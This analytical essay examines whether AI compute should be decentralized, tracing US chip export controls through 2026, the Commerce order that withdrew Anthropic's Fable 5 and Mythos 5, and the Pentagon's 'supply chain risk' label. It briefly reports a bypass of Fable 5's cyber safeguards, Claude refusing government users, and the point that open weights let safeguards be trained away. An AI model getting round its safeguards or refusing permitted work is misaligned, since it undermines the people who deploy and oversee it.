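Decentralists have several answers. Long expects payment to attract far more hardware than volunteering does. Toth and Oprisa argue that networks of smaller actors could train capable models if someone found a way to split training into tasks that consumer machines can do separately. Kryś and colleagues suggest that people who would never give a lab their conversations or car data might let a network train on it without moving it off their machines, an advantage the labs may not be able to copy.

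These answers are hard to combine with the claim that lagging models add little risk, because the closer a network gets to the frontier, the better it can compete with the labs and the more it can offer an attacker. Decentralists can avoid this problem only by specifying what the counterweight is for. Someone who wants to read about a banned topic doesn't need the best model in the world, but a country that wants to defend itself against a rival's best AI might.

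### Who answers for the model

Gretzinger's other objection would apply even if the technical problems were solved. The owners of a shared model have to decide what it may do, who may use it, and who is responsible when somebody uses it to commit fraud. A company can settle these questions by itself, but thousands of owners have to agree. Gretzinger expects that they will either be paralyzed by disagreements they have no way to resolve or be captured by a small, motivated minority.

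The evidence comes mostly from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members make collective decisions through programs on a blockchain. *Between Concentration and Decentralization* (Lau 2026), a student-journal article that draws on earlier research, reports that DAOs have repeatedly had low turnout and "whale dominance," meaning control by a few wealthy members. The two problems reinforce each other. If members with only a tenth of the votes take part, one member with slightly more than 5% of all votes can win every decision. Most DAOs don't run anything like an AI model, so their record suggests that distributed AI could have similar problems but doesn't show how likely or severe they would be.

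Lau also argues that decentralization, though meant to share responsibility, can leave no one responsible. A company can audit its model, correct it or take it offline, and a victim knows whom to sue. If a decentralized model gives someone dangerous medical advice, there may be no one who can do these things, and no one to sue.

Long relies on the owners' votes to prevent harmful changes. Decentralists can also point out that the present arrangement isn't very accountable. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developers of closed models decide on their own what counts as acceptable behavior. With published weights, people who dislike the owners' decisions can leave and develop their own version, which makes both paralysis and capture less serious. Members of Long's network couldn't take the weights with them, so their voting rules matter much more.

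Those rules also matter in an emergency. Owners who need weeks to agree can't stop a dangerous model in time, but a small committee with the power to stop it would itself be a control point. A designer could require several independent parties to approve a shutdown, but would then have to decide how many, who they are and who can replace them. A government designing an oversight agency faces much the same choices.

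### The questions that evidence can settle

Much of the disagreement turns on four questions about what happens in practice:

1. **Do governments and companies in fact capture control points?** To know how often they do, one has to look not only at abuses but also at powers that kept to their purpose, and at cases where a court or a competitor stopped the abuse.
2. **Can distributed compute reach a useful scale?** The answer depends on the use. A network that runs existing models privately needs far less compute than one that trains a rival to the best models, and only measured training runs can show how far the second is from working.
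3. **Would a decentralized network survive state pressure?** A government that can't find an operator can still go after chip sellers, developers, payments or internet connections. Older networks that governments have tried to suppress offer the best comparison, although none of them needed so much specialized hardware.
4. **Can anyone build oversight that resists capture?** One sceptic, Mueller, whose view Ansari reports, argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it as a general capability would take total control of computing infrastructure. If that is right, effective oversight would itself be the kind of power that decentralists fear. If narrower rules for the largest clusters are enough, a government could limit the most dangerous training without controlling everyone's computers, and the remaining problem would be to keep it within those rules.

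## How chip export controls came to serve trade and industrial policy

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, so chip controls are the longest record of a government using AI compute as a control point. Their original purpose was to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. By January 2026 the government was using the same licensing power to collect a quarter of the value of some sales to China and to give American buyers priority. Most people would call that a drift from the original purpose, but it is weaker evidence for what decentralists mainly fear, which is a government that decides who at home may build AI.

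### The military rationale and its first extensions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, justified the October 2022 controls mainly on military grounds. It argued that China could use advanced chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to plan military operations faster. It also mentioned human rights abuses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a wider aim of thwarting "military-civil fusion," China's policy of applying commercial advances in chips and AI to military purposes. BIS restricted sales to the whole country because a ban on sales to the army alone would have missed the companies that work with it.

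The first rule covered chips that were very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. BIS also began requiring licenses for exports to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slow enough to stay under the new limits.

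The 2023 extension closed loopholes in pursuit of the same aim, so it is poor evidence that BIS's policy had drifted. But that aim was broad from the start. A few weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That goal goes well beyond denying an army a particular weapon, and an official could use it to justify almost any restriction.

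The Biden administration went furthest with its AI diffusion rule, issued in its last week in office in January 2025. The rule would have let 18 close allies buy chips fairly freely and kept chips from China and other adversaries. Most other countries could each have bought roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, or more if buyers accepted extra security conditions. American cloud companies that wanted a general permit to build abroad would have had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries.

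This episode counts against the decentralist claim that safety powers outlast the reasons for creating them. A new administration inherited the most ambitious compute control any government had written and dropped it within four months. But the administration kept the older licensing power and soon used it for other purposes.

### A price for permission

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell even the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it reversed course, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the reversal to negotiations over rare-earth magnets, whose export China had restricted. In August it decided that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would get licenses in return for 15% of their revenue from the chips in China. Trump said he had asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for 20%, and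 that Huang had bargained him down.

The government's 15% share is hard to reconcile with the original rationale for the controls. If H20s in a Chinese supercomputer were dangerous in April, giving the US government a share of the money did not make them safer in August. Either the danger had been small all along, or the government had decided to accept it in exchange for revenue and magnets. The deal was also improvised. At the end of August, Nvidia reported that the government had still not published a regulation implementing it. Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 anyway.

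In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time with the government taking a 25% cut. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20. The announcement followed a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had spent months lobbying for looser rules.

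Trump's reasons were economic. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying that the policy would support jobs, strengthen manufacturing and "benefit American taxpayers." Huang has also argued for years, on security grounds, that if Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, Beijing will put more effort into developing its own. The argument is reasonable, but Huang's company sells the chips, and the sales give China better hardware in the meantime. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on security, judged the H200 a significant step up from anything China could get domestically.

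### How the 2026 arrangement works

The administration formalized the December deal with two measures in January 2026. BIS began reviewing license applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them. The next day, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and MI325X.

The 25% tariff applies to imports into the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and the customers are in China. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that BIS relaxed its policy only for exports *from the United States*. If Nvidia applied to send an H200 straight from Taiwan to China, BIS would still presume denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chip to the United States, where customs collects the tariff and an independent laboratory tests the chip, before it can go to China. CNAS concluded that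 the tariff and the licensing policy together amount to a 25% export fee.

The bands that define the tariff fit the deal closely. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists two bands. The first covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200. The second covers chips with a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second, which includes the MI325X. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory, so importers pay no such tariff on it. Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which is meant for imports that threaten national security, but it is hard to see why H200 imports would threaten the United States if H100 imports don't.

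The other conditions are more mixed:

| Condition | What it involves | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The seller confirms that no prohibited party will get the chips or use them remotely, and submits the customer's own screening procedures | Security |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory checks the chip's performance | Security, but it also brings the chip within reach of the tariff |
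| Volume cap | Total TPP sent to China and Macau stays below 50% of the total shipped to US customers | Industry, and a lead over China |
| Supply certification | The seller certifies that exports won't delay US customers or take chipmaking capacity from them | Industry |
| Tariff | Customs collects 25% of the chip's value | Revenue |
| Tariff exemptions | Chips for US data centers, startups, research and some other domestic uses enter without the charge | Industry |

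The screening rules impose serious conditions that follow directly from the 2022 rationale. A seller has to name its customers' remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and a Chinese cloud company has to promise not to transfer model weights secretly.

The volume cap is less clearly a security measure. If Nvidia had shipped the equivalent of a million H200s to American customers, it could send China just under half a million, and if American sales doubled, so would China's limit. The cap preserves a ratio, which makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China, commercially or militarily. Keeping the Chinese military below some dangerous capability would call for a fixed limit.

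The tariff also gives the government a financial reason to approve applications, since a denied one brings in no revenue. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If customs valued them at their sale price, the tariff brought in about $600 million. That doesn't mean officials approved any particular sale for the money, but the 2022 system created no such incentive.

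The legal route matters because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the main export control statute forbids fees for license applications. In a November 2026 letter, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the committees responsible for taxes and tariffs, called the arrangement "what appears to be an unconstitutional export tax system" (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The administration can reply that it taxes an import. The Supreme Court allowed a president to charge license fees on imported oil under Section 232 in 1976, but that oil, unlike the chips, stayed in the country.

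### Priority for American buyers

The supply certification resembles the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate put the act, which Nvidia opposed, into its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. A month later, BIS required the certification from Nvidia as a condition of selling the H200.

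The bill was designed as industrial policy. It was meant to ease a chip shortage for American companies, including startups, and would have used the licensing system because it already existed. Someone can support the bill and still agree that it has little to do with Chinese weapons.

It may also have been unnecessary for the H200. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argues in CSIS's *Export Controls* that Nvidia doesn't have to choose between making H200s for China and making its newer Vera Rubin chips for American customers. The two use different generations of TSMC's manufacturing process, different packaging and different memory. The comparison leaves out Blackwell, the generation in between, which TSMC makes on a process closely related to the H200's. So some competition for capacity is possible, though Howell is probably right that simply counting exported chips overstates it.

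Howell writes that the government has modified and expanded the 2022 controls, not always for national security, and has used them to raise money, pursue industrial policy and bargain over trade. This broader complaint is close to the decentralists'. But he wants the government to keep the existing security safeguards and otherwise leave Nvidia's production to the market, which would limit the government's power without distributing the chips more widely.

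### China's import controls

Chinese companies needed their own government's permission to import H200s, as well as an American license. In January 2026, days after BIS eased its policy, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, according to CSIS. The government also told technology companies to stop ordering them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

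China began admitting some of the chips in August, starting with deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing was also deciding case by case, to benefit Chinese chipmakers. Howell thinks Beijing sees domestic chips as the best long-term guarantee of its economic and national security.

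The trade stopped again. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, announced without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China.

### The inquiries into Nvidia, Megaspeed and the Commerce Department

Kress was in charge because of a scandal that had put the whole licensing system under investigation. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, runs Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers and rents Chinese companies remote access to them. American officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China. Huang resigned on November 12 after reports that he had had an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of working for China. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, a day after Trump publicly asked it to (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous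 vote*). Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

The licensing record is the best-documented part of the affair. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. By May 11, BIS had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million the two chipmakers had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military. BIS said it had also rejected sales, and Nvidia said its shipments had been legal, limited and subject to strict conditions.

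If Chinese companies had received all the approved chips, they would have gained about half as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That is a lot to license under a system meant to keep such chips from the Chinese military, even if every license was lawful.

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified about how BIS arrived at its conditions. According to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, Kessler sent Teter draft security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and collected their edits. At Kessler's request, he then joined a call among government agencies to present the companies' position. The committee says that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions,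 but the testimony doesn't establish that the government accepted any of the edits. Regulators often ask companies whether a rule is workable, but it is strange to have companies suggest edits to a security rule that is supposed to restrain them.

The most serious allegation is that Nvidia got the Commerce Department to drop its investigation of Megaspeed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report of this. Teter has confirmed part of it. He told the committee that he spoke to Kessler about Megaspeed and then asked enforcement officials about the case. He said they replied that sharing information about an ongoing investigation would be "highly unusual." His account does not establish that his questions stopped the investigation. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice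 Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) notes that the case went to the Justice Department at that department's request, which could mean that officials were taking it more seriously. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book." No charges were public at the start of December.

Huang and Teter disagree about when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and the difference could matter. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that Nvidia had stopped in June 2025, after inspections in which Megaspeed seemed unwilling to show some of its equipment. Teter, Nvidia's lawyer, puts the decision in October. According to the Times, Teter contacted the investigators in August. If Huang's date is right, Nvidia already distrusted Megaspeed when Teter asked about the government's case.

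Huang also admitted at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not given the Megaspeed executive confidential information.

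Other claims are less well established. Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Wyden and Neal allege that Trump approved the sales only after Huang and Nvidia had directed at least $26 million toward his personal priorities, such as the White House ballroom. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove an exchange, and their letter opened an investigation rather than reporting the results of one. According to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, also asked Lutnick to testify on December 10. Senators are considering a ban on exporting some very powerful chips to countries of concern, and a separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress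 review licenses.

### Drift, bargaining or failure

The drift toward trade and industrial policy is documented in published rules and did not require anyone to break the law, so the evidence for it would hold even if every allegation about Megaspeed were false. Officials justified the controls by citing weapons and military planning, but the rules now include a sales charge and a guarantee of supply for American customers.

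The July 2025 trade of H20 licenses for rare-earth magnets can be defended fairly well as ordinary bargaining. Export controls have never been purely military. The 2018 law behind them treats American leadership in technology and manufacturing as part of national security, and it directs officials to consider economic effects. The trade might even have made the country safer, since the magnets go into fighter jets as well as cars. But this defense doesn't explain the 15% or the 25%, because China conceded nothing in return for them, and the government was instead bargaining with an American company over how much the company would pay for permission to export.

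Many of the administration's critics in Congress complain instead that the government had a powerful control point and failed to use it. They say it approved sales to companies with military ties, missed smuggling, and left Chinese companies free to rent advanced chips abroad. BIS restricted such rentals only in mid-November 2026, in the middle of the scandal. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that overseas data centers serving companies from China and several other countries now have to identify their users, and that sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licenses. In an unusual step, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

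An agency that goes easy on a company because the company has influence is just as captured as one that persecutes its enemies. The complaint that the state did too little is therefore consistent with what decentralists fear, if money and lobbying are the reason for the laxity. The inquiries have not yet established whether they are. The published record does show that the controls began to serve other ends when officials stopped applying fixed thresholds and began to grant exceptions, since an official who can grant an exception can ask for something in return.

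However, even if the government was too lenient with Nvidia, it doesn't follow that compute should be distributed. Spreading it beyond anyone's control would make the leniency permanent.

### Whether the controls restricted developers at home

None of these rules required an American lab to get a license to buy chips and train a model in the United States. The 2026 changes mostly favored domestic developers, who got exemptions from the tariff and priority over Chinese buyers. This suggests that a government can redirect a security power toward its own economic ends for four years without using it to decide which of its citizens may build AI.

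According to Mayer Brown, the tariff exemption for US data centers covers only facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, enough to power roughly 80,000 H200s, not counting cooling. An established cloud company with a small data center might therefore pay a 25% charge that Amazon would not, unless it qualified for another exemption. The tariff covers only two chips, neither of them the newest, so the cost is probably small, but the exemption favors the companies that already own the most compute.

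The licensing power also gave the government leverage over Nvidia itself. Nvidia needs approval for billions of dollars of sales, so it has good reason to agree to a revenue share and to listen to the president's views on who should run the company. The board said it had reinstated Huang after an assessment involving senior government officials. Because Nvidia is a main supplier of the frontier labs, the government could also use this leverage to put pressure on the labs indirectly, though there is no evidence that it has used the export controls to do so.

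Developers in China experienced what decentralists warn about. They needed Washington's permission to buy a chip and Beijing's permission to receive it, and Beijing withheld its permission partly as industrial policy, to create a market for Chinese chipmakers. Decentralized compute would offer these developers only a partial way out, because a network still needs chips and the controls limit which chips its members can get. The 2023 US rules even covered gaming hardware of the kind that volunteers might contribute, so Nvidia replaced its fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, with a slower version for China.

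## When the US government ordered models withdrawn and blacklisted a lab

In 2026 the US government twice used national security powers against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow two military uses of its models. In June the Commerce Department applied export law, which it had used mostly on chips, to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off worldwide. Both actions are closer to what decentralists fear than the chip controls were, because they targeted an American developer. But in both cases officials pressured the company and left its chips alone.

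### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a smaller group, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model.

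Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter because it informs one company that a particular export needs a license. The government doesn't publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers, and that broader public restrictions often follow.

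Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds he gave:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
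- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither had ever been applied this broadly. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't identify the item. The Biden administration's diffusion rule had covered model weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send text to a service and get text back. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Lutnick also used a regulation about military intelligence in particular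 countries to require a license for every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

The order covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access to both models too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig points out that checking direct logins wouldn't have been enough, because many people use the models through other companies' software, which passes their requests along automatically. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models.

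### How serious the bypass was

The government acted because it had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's security team reportedly told the White House about the method (InfoQ, 2026). If it worked broadly, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have had something close to Mythos 5, which can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had kept that version from the general public, so the government had reason to take the report seriously.

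Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic conceded that no developer can yet make unbreakable safeguards, but argued that recalling models for a flaw of this size would stop nearly all new releases.

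Outsiders couldn't tell who was right. The government published neither its letter nor its evidence, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down. There was also no published standard for how serious a bypass has to be before the government may order a model withdrawn. Members of Congress wrote to Commerce on June 18, asking it to explain its legal authority and how it evaluates models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

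Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

### How the order ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, the customer that challenged the order in court, is an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion sued on June 23 and asked a federal court to cancel the order. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to an AI model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

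On June 26 Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed restricted, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if the worry is who uses the model. For a few days, only organizations the government had approved could use the most capable model on the market.

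Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of bypasses. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

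Legion then dropped its suit, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. One of its lawyers had wanted to know "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Fable 5 came back on July 1, after less than three weeks. Most lawsuits take longer than that, so the government may never have to defend such orders in court if it keeps them short. Even an outage that short can seriously damage a small company that depends on the model.

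### Requests in place of orders

OpenAI also limited a release that month, though it had received no such order. On June 26 it announced that only a small group of partners would get GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

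On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework under which developers could offer their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Politico had reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. So by the time OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6, it had seen what could happen to a company that kept a model on the market against the government's wishes. Both sides knew that an order could follow if OpenAI refused, which made the request easier to make.

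In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both labs had found weaknesses in algorithms that protect the internet. Their joint statement of December 5 announced no pause, though they had restricted access to their findings. The agency had a good reason to ask, but an informal request gives courts no order to review. It also works only while so few labs can do the research that an agency can contact all of them.

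### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that operate without human control. It argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

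On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

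Hegseth then issued formal labels under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the first, under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in federal court in San Francisco, where it also challenged the wider ban. The second rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, review such decisions. The two courts went in opposite directions:

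| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin blocks the first label and the wider ban while the case continues |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Three judges refuse to pause the second label |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Lin rules that the first label and the wider ban were unlawful |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | The judges uphold the second label by two votes to one |

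In April the D.C. Circuit judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), they gave more weight to keeping courts from managing how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict."

In a scathing August ruling, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models, which the government later backed away from. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining reason was that officials didn't trust Anthropic,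 partly because the company had criticized them in the press. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), disagreed about the motive. He wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it wanted more AI regulation. The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would do this by training Claude to refuse tasks, and noted that Claude had refused government users before.

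The best-known refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that the usage limits on the military version were purely contractual. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. This is a strong answer to the fear that Anthropic would disable Claude during a battle, but a weaker one to the fear that it would train the next version to refuse more.

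On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open as of November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The September ruling did not revive the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

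### Whether the government abused its powers

The government's best argument in the Pentagon dispute is that a customer may choose its suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. Few people would want a company to decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

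But Hegseth went much further than that when he told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. If the Pentagon had only wanted a more compliant supplier, it could have canceled the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The wider ban is the best evidence in either dispute that officials used a security power to punish a company. The label that survived in September is narrower, but it worries other suppliers too. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A contractor that builds limits into its product now has to consider that the Pentagon may treat them as manipulation.

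The June order is less clearly an abuse. Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out again, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted it and Commerce did not explain why only its models needed a license. But there was a reported bypass, OpenAI also had to limit a release, and none of the three commitments Lutnick listed required Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance or weapons. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration wanted the flaw fixed and Fable 5 back as soon as possible. More likely, officials had a real worry and no suitable law, so they stretched an old one. That is still a problem, because if the power has no published limits, an official with worse motives could use it in the same way and outsiders could not tell the difference.

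### Control through a company and control through chips

Lutnick's order worked within hours because Anthropic kept the weights to itself, ran the models as a service and obeyed American law. He didn't need to know where any of the chips were. These disputes therefore don't show that compute oversight is dangerous, since a country without any would have been just as able to do what the United States did in 2026. Compute matters indirectly, because training a model like Fable 5 takes so much of it that only a few companies can do it, and officials need to give orders only to those few.

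If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, a letter on June 12 would have been too late. Legion could have rented machines and run the model for its Canadian developers, at some expense, and a Russian intelligence service could have done the same. Neither would have needed a clever way around the safeguards, because people with the weights can train them away. The government could still have cut off many ordinary users by telling American cloud companies to stop serving the model to foreigners. An order before June 9 would have been far more effective, since a developer that hasn't published its weights is as easy to stop as Anthropic was.

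The Pentagon's label would have partly worked even if the model's weights had been published, because the military can forbid its contractors to use any software. The ban would have cost the developer less if it earned little from those contractors. But the dispute might never have arisen, because the Pentagon could have run the model on its own computers and trained it to stop refusing. The developer could have objected only by citing its license. This is a drawback for people who want open weights as a protection against a surveillance state, because the developer loses most of its power to say no.

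A model trained by many parties would be harder to withdraw, though perhaps not yet, because the decentralized runs so far have had some organization behind them, and Lutnick could write to it just as he wrote to Amodei. If a network had no coordinator, he could still threaten its members. On his theory that letting a foreigner use a model remotely is an export, every American who contributed a machine might need a license, and many would probably disconnect their machines rather than risk prosecution. The model would then survive only if machines abroad held enough copies of its fragments.

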